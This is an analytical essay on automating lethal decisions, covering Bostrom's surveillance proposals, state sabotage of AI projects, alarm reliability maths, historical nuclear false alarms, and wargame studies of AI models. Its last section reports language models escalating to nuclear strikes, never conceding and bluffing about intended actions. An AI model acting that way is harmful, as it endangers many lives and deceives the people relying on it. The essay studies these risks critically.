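Bostrom illustrates preventive policing with a device he ironically calls a "freedom tag". Everyone wears one around the neck. Its cameras and microphones continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's actions, including hand movements, and any nearby objects. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station.

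A human "freedom officer" then watches and listens, and decides whether to speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. Software and other people monitor the officers to prevent abuse. In a variation, the software sends an anonymous version of the feed to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of them think it deserves investigation.

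Software therefore does the watching and sorting, while a person decides what happens to the wearer. The software still has considerable power, since nobody looks at most of the feeds it classifies as innocent. But it does not order arrests or killings, so someone could accept all of Bostrom's argument and still reject automated lethal force.

Bostrom also warns that a blogger might one day publish an easy method of mass destruction, leaving only hours or days to respond. Because a surveillance system takes years to build, he argues that it might have to be built in advance and kept on standby. This is a reason to prepare early, but a much weaker reason to remove people from the decision, because an official who already has a plan and a telephone can do a lot in a few hours.

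### Is such an invention likely?

Bostrom calls it an open question whether the urn contains a black ball, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it doesn't.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely to invent something that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much policing. He regards the two hypotheses as ends of a range. He says he implicitly believed in the friendly world for most of his life, but now takes the vulnerable one seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive exploration of basic science should continue forever.

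An easy method of mass destruction could exist without anyone having stumbled on it. Nielsen points out that dangerous inventions rarely come about by accident, because they come from people who understand enough to know where to look. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium dust under a thin protective coating. Its inhabitants would have no experience of fire and good reason to think it impossible. But once they understood the chemistry, anyone with a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the planet alight.

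This shows that a long safe record is weak evidence about the future. It does not establish the probability of disaster, and nobody has a reliable estimate. The lack of an estimate matters less for a modest precaution, such as monitoring disease outbreaks, than for a permanent power to kill. Monitoring is worthwhile even if the chance of disaster is small, and it is useful in the meantime.

### Could only central power stop it?

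In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković thinks Bostrom gives up too quickly on steering technology. He proposes mapping the relationships between technologies, including ones that do not exist yet, to find dangerous lines of development before anyone reaches them. He says a driver who knows nothing about engines might think a broken car is hopeless because it has thousands of parts, but a mechanic has a good idea of which parts fail.

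A map of unprecedented dangers would be far less reliable than a mechanic's diagnosis, because mechanics have seen many broken cars. A good map would also be useful to the people it was meant to stop. Bostrom himself notes that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information. Still, the map would not have to include every danger to be useful, and a government could keep the most dangerous parts secret.

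Several narrower measures would make the city case less likely without requiring anyone to wear a tag. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, tighter checks on customers of biotechnology suppliers, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines. He also favours protective technology such as better air filtration. Nielsen notes that a microbe's ability to cause a pandemic depends partly on people's existing immunity, so a pathogen that is a black ball in one world could cause a manageable outbreak in another.

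Bostrom replies that such measures protect only against particular dangers, and perhaps only for a while. He is right that they would not stop easy nukes. But he was looking for a solution to every possible black ball, and stopping a pathogen does not require one if specific measures work.

Even if policing had to be universal, it would not have to be under one authority. Bostrom discusses designs in which several independent parties must all agree before a surveillance system can operate. Every country could also police its own population, but a single country that refused might be enough to let the pathogen out. To deal with such a country, Bostrom sees a need for some power above states. He says that, for the hypothesis alone, one dominant superpower able to impose a solution would in theory be enough. He does not recommend that outcome, but the fact that it would be enough shows that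 his argument has little to do with whether the power is legitimate.

### Would the power be less dangerous than the threat?

Bostrom acknowledges that strong surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow an alternative. He calls a surveillance system kept in reserve "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone might activate it. He doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh these dangers, but he suggests that a careful project in calm times might prevent a worse one from starting in a panic.

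His critics think the danger begins earlier, with how the problem is described. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, distinguish a threat, which looms and has a direct cause, from a risk, which may be distant and uncertain. Governments traditionally claim exceptional powers to meet threats. If risks justify the same powers, the emergency need never end, because something could always go wrong. Hobson and Corry also fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests in the name of humanity.

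Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, use the term "response risk" for the possibility that measures against catastrophe do more harm than good. They object to giving a small, unrepresentative group so much influence over which risks everyone else should run. This criticism is especially strong in the city case, because the people who set the 90% threshold would probably live elsewhere.

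Some of the criticism overstates what Bostrom recommends. Ćirković defends him against Hobson and Corry, arguing that Bostrom's measures become more severe only as the threat does. A reader of *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly replied that Bostrom himself discusses the dangers of surveillance. *on the vulnerable world hypothesis*, another post there, opposes worldwide surveillance under present conditions, partly because it could make totalitarian rule permanent, though its author says they have little confidence in the arguments. This opposition is a judgement about the balance of risks, which Bostrom leaves open.

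Ćirković himself objects that surveillance could increase the threat. He names the objection after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He argues that oppression creates some of the people who want to destroy civilisation, so surveillance that becomes oppressive would create more of them and seem to justify still more surveillance. He would rather prevent and reverse radicalisation.

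Some rough numbers help here. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. Suppose a technology could devastate civilisation if enough of them used it, and that nobody knows how many is enough. If the answer is equally likely to fall within each factor of ten between one and a million, the chance that 8,000 are enough is

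log₁₀(8,000) ÷ 6 ≈ 65%.

Halving the residual to 4,000 would reduce the chance only from 65% to 60%, a cut of about 8%. This is why Bostrom expects little from changing people's motives. He estimates that halving the group would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

The calculation is a problem for Ćirković's remedy, but it also shows that surveillance would have to be nearly perfect. A system that stopped 99.9% of 8,000 would-be attackers would miss eight, and one person with the right pathogen could be enough to cause a catastrophe. If surveillance doubled the number of would-be attackers, as Ćirković fears it might, the system would miss 16. No one has measured that effect, and his evidence for it is largely a novel and the history of totalitarian regimes, but a government that needs to stop nearly every attacker would still have to take it into account.

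### Force against AI projects

Bostrom mentions a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as a possible Type 2a vulnerability. The leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a competitor willing to take more risk. Some writers have concluded that states should be ready to stop such projects by force.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They argue that major powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects, for example by cyberattack, and that the threat of sabotage could discourage any of them from making a destabilising bid for superintelligence. They say they are describing a situation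 that may soon exist, not advocating attacks, and that states could build a stable system of deterrence on it.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or the supply of AI chips. Ideally, countries would restrain themselves to avoid provoking any sabotage.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is limited. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when there is physical evidence of it. A state that carries out a threat of sabotage acts before its rival has finished the system, so it must rely on predictions, as with any preventive action. In 2025 the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold raised a related objection, that the scheme depends on states observing each other's progress towards superintelligence, which is difficult. A state might attack a harmless project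 or miss a dangerous one. Defenders can reply that large data centres are hard to hide and that spies are good at getting into companies. But it is much easier to detect a data centre than to know what its software will be able to do next month.

In a 2023 article for *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, called for an international agreement to halt large AI training runs worldwide. He argued that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre with an air strike, even in a country that had not joined the agreement, and he accepted some risk of nuclear war to stop such runs. Critics accused him of calling for violence. He replied that he meant states using force to uphold the agreement, and that he opposed attacks by individuals.

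That answer deals with vigilantes but not with a country that never signed the treaty. States can agree in advance to let others enforce a treaty against them, but a non-member has agreed to nothing. Bombing its data centre would also be hard to justify under Webster's standard unless an attack or a loss of control was close. Yudkowsky's case depends on his belief that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would very probably kill everyone. If he is right, a limited war could be the lesser evil, but if that outcome is much less likely, bombing a nuclear-armed country's data centre might be the greater danger.

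Both proposals leave the decision to states, and automation would add little to either. Building a large data centre takes months, and large training runs usually last weeks or longer, so leaders have time to examine the evidence, negotiate and warn the other side. An automatic trigger might make the threat of sabotage more credible, but it would also turn a mistaken intelligence report into an attack. The argument for automation would be stronger if AI systems began improving themselves so fast that a project could become dangerous overnight. Even then, a machine could cut the power or disconnect a network while people decided whether to launch air strikes.

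A more extreme proposal does have a machine take the action. *Superintelligence Strategy* contrasts its approach with calls for a "pivotal act", in which someone, possibly outside government, uses advanced AI to do something like melt the world's AI chips so that nobody can lose control of a superintelligence. Whoever did this would have to trust one very powerful AI to stop all the others.

### What the city case would require

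The hypothetical system is 90% confident that someone has released a pathogen. That figure covers only the first of several things that would have to be true before killing everyone in the city was necessary:

1. The release is real.
2. The pathogen spreads well enough, and kills often enough, to cause far more than a million deaths elsewhere despite vaccines, treatment and quarantine.
3. Nobody carrying it has already left.
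4. Killing everyone would contain it, whereas closing the roads and keeping people indoors would not.
5. Waiting even an hour for a second test would be too late.

If the last four are each 80% likely given the ones before, the chance that all five hold is 0.9 × 0.8^4, or about 37%. This figure is generous, because meeting some of the conditions makes others harder to meet. If 2,000 people leave the city every hour and the sensors take three hours to raise the alarm, 6,000 people will have left by then. If each has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being infected, the chance that no infected person has left is 0.999^6000, or about 0.25%. The system would be killing a million people to contain an infection that had almost certainly already left the city.

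A faster alarm improves the odds of containing an outbreak by quarantine as well as by lethal force. If the sensors work within minutes, few people will have caught the pathogen, and the police may need to seal off only a few streets. Immediate killing is necessary only if the pathogen has spread too widely for quarantine to hold, has not yet crossed the city limits, and will cross them before anyone can run another test. Such a pathogen is conceivable, but the system would have to recognise it from the first readings, and no one would have seen such an outbreak before.

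## How reliable an automatic decision would have to be

The system in the city case reports with 90% confidence that someone has released a pathogen. That figure depends on how common such attacks are as well as on how good the sensor is, so no sensor can produce it alone. If attacks are very rare, even an excellent sensor will produce mostly false alarms.

### The chance that an alarm is true

Let p be the chance of an attack on a given day, before anyone has looked at a sensor. Let s be the chance that the system detects a real attack, and f the chance that it raises a false alarm on a day without one. The chance of a true alarm that day is ps, and the chance of a false one is (1 − p)f. If an alarm sounds, the chance P that it is true is therefore

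P = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose there is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack on any day, the system detects 99% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm on one quiet day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. Over 100,000 days, or 274 years, there would be about one attack and ten false alarms, so only about 9% of alarms would be real.

The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody can measure. If a diplomatic crisis raises the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, the same alarm from the same equipment is about 91% likely to be true. But crises also bring more missile tests, jamming and troop movements. If these make false alarms ten times as frequent, P falls back to about 50%. A rule based only on the sensor reading would account for neither change. Software could take politics into account, but someone would have to supply an estimate of how likely war was that day.

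The formula can also show how rare false alarms would have to be. With the same p and s, the city system's report of 90% would be accurate only if it gave a false alarm about once in 2,500 years. Even that requirement is too lenient, because it assumes a daily risk of 1 in 100,000 for one city, which would mean a release somewhere among a hundred such cities about every three years. If the true risk is lower, the sensors would have to give false alarms even less often.

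Engineers can usually reduce false alarms by making a system less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks. American nuclear command has a version of this problem. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes its "always/never rule", under which the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never go off without that order.

### A second sensor

Adding a second sensor and acting only when both report an attack would also reduce false alarms. If the second sensor is as good as the first and fails for entirely unrelated reasons, the chance that both give a false alarm on the same quiet day is f², or 1 in 100 million. The pair would detect a real attack slightly less often, about 98% of the time, but P would rise from 9% to 99.9%.

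The gain depends on the two sensors failing independently. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both, such as a shared computer or a power cut, P drops to about 91%. If one in ten does, P is about 49%, and if all of them do, the second sensor adds nothing. The number of sensors is a poor guide to safety, because two satellites from different manufacturers may still send their data through the same program.

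### When to act and when to wait

Even a perfectly calculated P does not settle what to do. Let Lf be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and Lw the extra loss from failing to act on a true one. Acting risks an expected loss of (1 − P)Lf, and holding back risks P × Lw. Acting is the better choice when

P > Lf / (Lf + Lw).

For a nuclear launch on warning, the threshold is very high if the country has submarines that can retaliate later. Launching by mistake starts a nuclear war, while waiting during a real attack mainly means losing the missiles in silos. If the mistake is 1,000 times as bad as that loss, P has to exceed 99.9%. Two perfectly independent sensors of the kind described above would only just bring P to that level, and a small shared fault would keep it well below. The threshold is lower for a country that could lose its whole arsenal in one strike, because it could lose more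 by waiting.

In the city case, by contrast, the threshold is only 5%. Destroying the city by mistake kills a million people, while failing to act against an escaped pathogen that would kill 20 million leads to 19 million more deaths than acting. Here P has to be the chance that killing everyone would contain the outbreak. The earlier estimate gave a 37% chance that all the necessary conditions hold, which is above the threshold, so under the formula the system should destroy the city. Under the less generous assumption that 6,000 people have already left, P is about 0.1%, and the system should not destroy it.

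But a designer who expected a billion deaths would get a threshold of 0.1%, about the same as that low estimate. For every 1,000 cities a system destroyed at this threshold, it would destroy 999 needlessly. Someone who cares only about expected deaths might accept this if the figure of a billion were right. That figure would come from a forecast of an outbreak nobody had seen, and a tenfold error in it would change the threshold about tenfold.

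The formula also assumes that the decision must be made immediately. Often a third option is to wait for more information, which is especially valuable when an action cannot be undone. Suppose a conclusive laboratory test would take one hour. At 90% confidence, acting immediately carries a 10% chance of killing a million people for nothing, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. If the release is real, suppose the delay would lead to d additional deaths. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.9 × d, so waiting is better unless the delay would lead to more than about 111,000 deaths. Closing the roads in the meantime would help limit d.

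So waiting can be right at 90% confidence even though the threshold for acting is 5%. Waiting is worth less if the test is poor, and nothing if the result would arrive too late. It does not require a person, since engineers could program a machine to wait, but they would have to foresee what further evidence might become available and how long it would take to arrive.

### What testing can establish

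Suppose engineers run a system through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is r per trial, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − r)^n. For large n, this falls to 5% when r is about 3/n. The test therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

To support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 10,000 days, the system would need to run for 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm. The city system's required rate, one false alarm in 2,500 years, would take about 7,500 years to demonstrate this way. Engineers can gather evidence faster by running many copies at once. A hundred detectors produce 36,500 detector-days in a year, which is good evidence about faults in individual detectors but much weaker evidence about a fault in the software they all share. A major update may also make the earlier record irrelevant.

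Days without an attack provide real data on false alarms, but detection is harder to test. Some evidence comes from missile launches. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes how satellites spotted the heat of launches in a conventional war and passed warnings to Patriot air-defence batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia. Together with routine missile tests, these launches show that satellites can detect a rocket. However, nobody has ever observed a large nuclear missile attack, and there is even less evidence on detecting the release of an engineered pathogen.

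Simulations can supply millions of attacks, but the 3/n bound holds only if the trials resemble the conditions in which the system will work. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) describes how an American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon in 1960 and signaled a missile attack. Simulating more missiles would not have revealed this problem unless the simulations also included echoes from the moon.

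Deliberate deception is worse, because it breaks the assumption that false alarms arrive at some steady rate. An enemy who knows what triggers a system can try to produce those readings. A terrorist group that could not make a deadly pathogen might only have to fake the sensor readings for one, and the government's own system would kill the people in the city. A joint statement by security organisations, *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use of a Nuclear Weapon* (European Leadership Network, 2026), warns that even non-state groups can now launch cyberattacks that might disrupt nuclear early warning. Keeping the trigger secret would make deception harder, but a state that wants its automatic response to deter anyone has to make at least part of it public.

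People can be fooled too, but a person may wonder who would benefit from the alarm. An attacker also cannot practice fooling a particular president the way he could practice on a stolen copy of a program.

### The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, lists five alarms in eight months at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. If that were the normal rate, and if attacks were as rare as in the illustration above, about one alarm in 2,000 would be real. This figure understates the reliability of the warning system as a whole, because the period was unusually bad and none of these alarms led to more than precautions, such as sending up fighters or starting bombers' engines. But it is a fair estimate of the odds a program would face if it acted on the first report.

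On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning system. According to the National Security Archive, screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America. Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not on board.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says the escalation stopped because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, which made officers sceptical from the start, and because radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no missiles. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The military spent $16 million on a separate site so that it would no longer test software on the live system.

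On 3 June 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip caused a false warning of a missile attack. NORAD checked its communication lines by continually sending other command posts a blank attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing zeros with twos, so the warnings showed first 2 and then 200 submarine-launched missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. The satellites and radars showed nothing unusual, and commanders called off the alert.

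Three days later, the equipment produced another false warning of a missile attack while NORAD was running it to find the fault. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that afternoon, reports that some bomber crews started their engines again.

All three alarms came from testing or maintenance. NORAD responded by changing the format of its test messages and adding checks on outgoing ones. It also added human review to catch computer errors. Its commander had to release every outgoing warning, and a declassified document at the National Security Archive describes a secure telephone line that would let officers override a false computer report.

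Whether a program following a fixed rule would have launched depends on where it got its data. In June 1980, a program acting on NORAD's outgoing messages would have launched, while one connected directly to the satellites and radars would not have, because the bad numbers entered after the sensors. That direct connection is an advantage of a well-designed machine, but in November 1979 it would have helped only if the simulation could not also have reached the program.

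The other two alarms on the list involved real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the American west coast mistook part of an old rocket that was about to fall from orbit for a submarine-launched missile. William Odom, a colonel on the White House staff, got a telephone call at four in the morning. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National Security Archive, 2022) quotes him wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands in a training exercise. Odom reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980) that the area where one of them might land included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

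GAO thought that the errors with the simulation and the chip were preventable but that false reports of launches could recur because "no system can be built to cover all exceptions".

In the most famous story from this period, an official used a few minutes well, although the details are uncertain. As Robert Gates, later the secretary of defense, told it, Odom telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski asked for confirmation before waking the president. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200. He called a third time, a minute before Brzezinski meant to ring President Carter, to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive placed this in November 1979, while Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to June 1980.

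Harold Brown, the defense secretary, told Carter that another malfunction might well cause another false alert, but that "human safeguards" would prevent anything irretrievable. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident. He pointed out that officers might have been much jumpier if the false alert had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a crisis between the two countries.

### Petrov and the Norwegian rocket

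The next well-known alarm did come at a tense time. On 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the heat of rocket engines. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm.

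Petrov later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that he did not trust the new system. Ground radars had not confirmed the warning. He also said that he had not been certain. He kept a false warning from going up the chain of command as a real one. But it goes too far to say that he alone prevented a war, because he had no authority to launch anything and his superiors might well have wanted more evidence.

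A fixed rule that accepted the satellite data as correct would have reported an attack, and an automatic launcher connected to it would have fired. A programmer could have written Petrov's reasoning into the rule, for instance by making it ignore any warning of fewer than 50 missiles. That would have prevented a launch in 1983 but not in November 1979, when the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind their radars before a larger attack. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but nobody had told the crews. Officers activated the briefcase from which President Boris Yeltsin could order a launch. Within minutes the radars showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and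 the alert ended. Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to launching.

The paperwork had failed, but the radars had worked. A second sensor would have helped little, since it would have correctly reported the same rocket. Waiting did help, because each extra minute of tracking made the rocket's path clearer.

The table shows what three simple rules would probably have done. For every column except the first, the assumption is that each program read its sensors directly, not through the faulty computers.

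| Alarm | Launch on any single warning | Launch if satellites and radars agree | Launch only after nuclear explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1979, simulated attack | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| March 1980, Soviet training launches | Possible launch | Possible launch | No launch |
| June 1980, faulty chip | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| September 1983, sunlight on clouds | Launch | No launch | No launch |
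| January 1995, research rocket | Possible launch | Possible launch | No launch |

The rule in the last column, on which the Soviet dead hand was based, avoids a launch every time. The nearest equivalent in the city case would be to wait until people fell ill, but by then the infection might have spread too far.

These cases are too few to show that people are reliable. People ended all seven alarms (the five at NORAD, Petrov's and the Norwegian one) without a launch. The reasoning behind the 3/n bound, with the more exact calculation needed for so few trials, only supports the claim that people would wrongly launch on fewer than about 35% of such alarms. The true figure may be far lower.

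### When people were wrong and the sensors were right

On 3 July 1988, during a fight with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's equipment had recorded an aircraft climbing and broadcasting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain it was descending towards them and reported a code they associated with Iranian fighters. The Navy's investigation concluded that the sensors had worked and that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to misread the data.

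This is a strong case for automation. A program does not get frightened, and one that took the altitude straight from the radar would have detected that the aircraft was climbing. It might have fired anyway, since the airliner was flying towards the ship and had not answered radio warnings. The equipment was also partly to blame, because the large displays in the control room did not show altitude and the crew had to read it from a small screen. A better display might have prevented the disaster without giving the machine more authority.

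Patriot batteries made the opposite kind of mistake during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, an American F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. People were present both times, but the crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. They had little information besides the software's classification, and their training had encouraged them to trust it.

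The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later noted how much friendly traffic there had been. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while some 60 Patriot units from the United States and four other countries monitored the sky, so the system had millions of chances to misread a friendly aircraft. Iraq fired very few missiles by comparison. Most alarms are false when attacks are rare, and for the same reason even a tiny error rate was likely to kill someone.

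The two cases also differ in that every Patriot unit with the same software would tend to misidentify the same aircraft in the same way, while another crew in the position of the Vincennes might have read the altitude correctly. The captain of a nearby American frigate did judge that the aircraft was no threat.

### Where a machine could be the better judge

A machine is likely to do better than a person when the task is narrow and frequent, errors show up quickly, and nobody is trying to deceive the machine. Reading an aircraft's altitude is such a task, and so is much of the work of sorting sensor data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to weed out false missile tracks using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with recordings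 of known missiles, or detect when a broken sensor is producing strange readings, which might have been useful in June 1980.

These uses would lower f, which would make every alarm more informative. Agahi's main reservation is that recognising a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military circumstances that the software may lack information about. In 1995, for example, the most important fact was in a letter from Norway. Agahi also cites the February 2026 strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without checking the underlying intelligence.

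Software could also have the power to stop an attack without having the power to order one. Suppose an official would wrongly approve one false alarm in 20, and a program that examines the evidence separately would do the same. If both have to agree, and their errors are unrelated, they would wrongly approve only one false alarm in 400. But they would also miss more real attacks. If each would correctly approve a response to 95% of them, together they would approve about 90%. Requiring both to agree makes sense when acting by mistake is much worse than failing to act, as with a nuclear launch by a country that can still retaliate later. Someone who believes in the city case would say that a missed attack is worse, which would make the requirement a mistake.

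The gain disappears if the official looks only at what the program displays, because the decision then depends almost entirely on the program's assessment.

### Fail-safe reviews

Several organisations want nuclear-armed states to look for faults of this kind before an alarm exposes them. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* defines a fail-safe review as a periodic, comprehensive study of a state's nuclear weapon systems, meant to find weaknesses that could lead to accidental or unauthorised use. A review might strengthen measures such as coded locks on weapons and the rule that no single person can launch one. In 2022 Congress required a new American review, and the reviewers finished it in 2024.

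In February 2026, the European Leadership Network and its partners called on all nuclear-armed states to strengthen their safeguards, and suggested such reviews as one way to do it. The signatories included a former chief of Pakistan's army and a former head of India's nuclear forces. They stressed that each country could act alone, without a treaty or foreign inspectors. They also asked the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider a joint statement of support.

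In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* proposed a new generation of reviews for systems that use AI. Earlier reviews could assume that equipment behaved largely as designed and that engineers could test it adequately, but the article argues that these assumptions may no longer hold. It adds that people who build advanced AI generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear officials do not understand advanced AI. It also recommends that governments look beyond launch decisions to AI used in intelligence, targeting and cyber operations, because these can shape what a leader believes during a crisis.

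How urgent this is depends partly on how far the technology has spread. Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon for the time being, although work continued in areas such as cybersecurity. That is a reason to start now, while there is less to examine and changes are easier to make.

NORAD's history suggests that reviews can find real problems but that finding them may not be enough. GAO had criticised the command's computers and their fragmented management in 1978, a year before the first of the alarms. GAO (1985) later told Congress that NORAD had added backup systems but was still using incompatible computers.

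A good review would trace which sensors share a computer, a power supply or software, since a hidden connection can undo most of the benefit of having two sensors. It would also check how test data could reach the live system, and reviewers would repeat both checks after every major update. States would review their own systems and keep most of the results secret, so other countries would have to take much of this on trust. Reviewers could reduce false alarms, but they would still have almost no real attacks to test the system's decisions against.

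## How current AI models decide in simulated nuclear crises

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could consider diplomatic reports as well as the sensor readings that a fixed rule relies on. Nobody can test its judgement in a real nuclear crisis, so researchers use simulated ones.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of simulated countries and found that all of them tended to escalate, occasionally to nuclear attack. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues repeated this result in 2025 with 12 newer models. In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China, and that the models' answers changed with the details of the scenario. Later experiments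 strongly confirm that the details matter, but their results differ on how often models choose nuclear weapons.

### Payne's tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on a tournament between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely inspired by the Cold War, one with better technology and more warheads and the other with a larger army. Each pair of models met six times and each model played a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

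A turn went as follows:

1. Each model assessed the situation, its opponent and its own abilities.
2. It predicted what the opponent would do next.
3. It announced what it intended to do and separately chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff.
4. The program revealed both actions at the same time, so neither model could wait to see the other's move.
5. The side that had taken the more forceful action generally gained territory, and both sides lost some of their forces.

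The models chose from 30 actions, described in words, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The program gave each action a number between −95 and 1,000, which the models did not see. A tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, a threat to destroy major cities 850, and all-out strategic nuclear war 1,000.

Payne also built in accidents. Each time a model took a nuclear action, even announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, there was a 5% to 15% chance that the program would make the action one to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident knew it was one. If the chance is 10%, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one accident, and 86% of the games had one. The program imposed these escalations at random, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's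 tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, described them as cases in which the models had chosen to go further than their own reasoning justified.

### How often the models used nuclear weapons

The table shows how often each model reached each level. Each model made 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat to destroy cities | Strategic nuclear war |
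|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents three cases, only one of them deliberate. Gemini chose strategic nuclear war on the fourth turn of a game in which its instructions included a warning of an imminent enemy first strike. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, and an accident escalated it to all-out war.

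News coverage of the study usually cites 95%, but not always for the same thing. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) uses it for nuclear signalling, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* uses it for games with at least one tactical strike. Payne gives 95%, or 20 of 21 games, for both. The figure for tactical strikes is higher than any model's own rate because it counts a game if either side used a weapon. The table shows tactical use in 32 of 42 appearances, or 76%, when each side is counted separately. Some of these uses may have been accidents, since the table counts accidents in its last column.

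Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action they chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, a real step back that still gives the other side nothing. They did this 45 times, in about 7% of their choices. Tangermann, in *Something Very Alarming Happens When You Give AI the Nuclear Codes*, quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on the 2024 study with Rivera, as saying that AI almost seems to understand escalation but not de-escalation.

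The rules of the game may explain much of this. A model that held back while its opponent escalated lost territory, and losing enough territory meant losing the game. The instructions also made backing down sound disastrous. In one scenario, backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another, failing to strike first meant "certain destruction". A person who wanted to win might never have conceded either, but Payne did not have people play the same games, so we can't tell.

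Nuclear threats did not work well. The opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 25% of 268 nuclear actions. For tactical strikes, the paper gives the rate as 18% in one place and 14% in another. Believable threats did not guarantee caution either. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, yet they were using nuclear weapons by turn 4 and finished their game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible, but they played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. These are single games with different scenarios, but they suggest that Schelling's logic of commitment depends a good deal on what each side is committed to doing.

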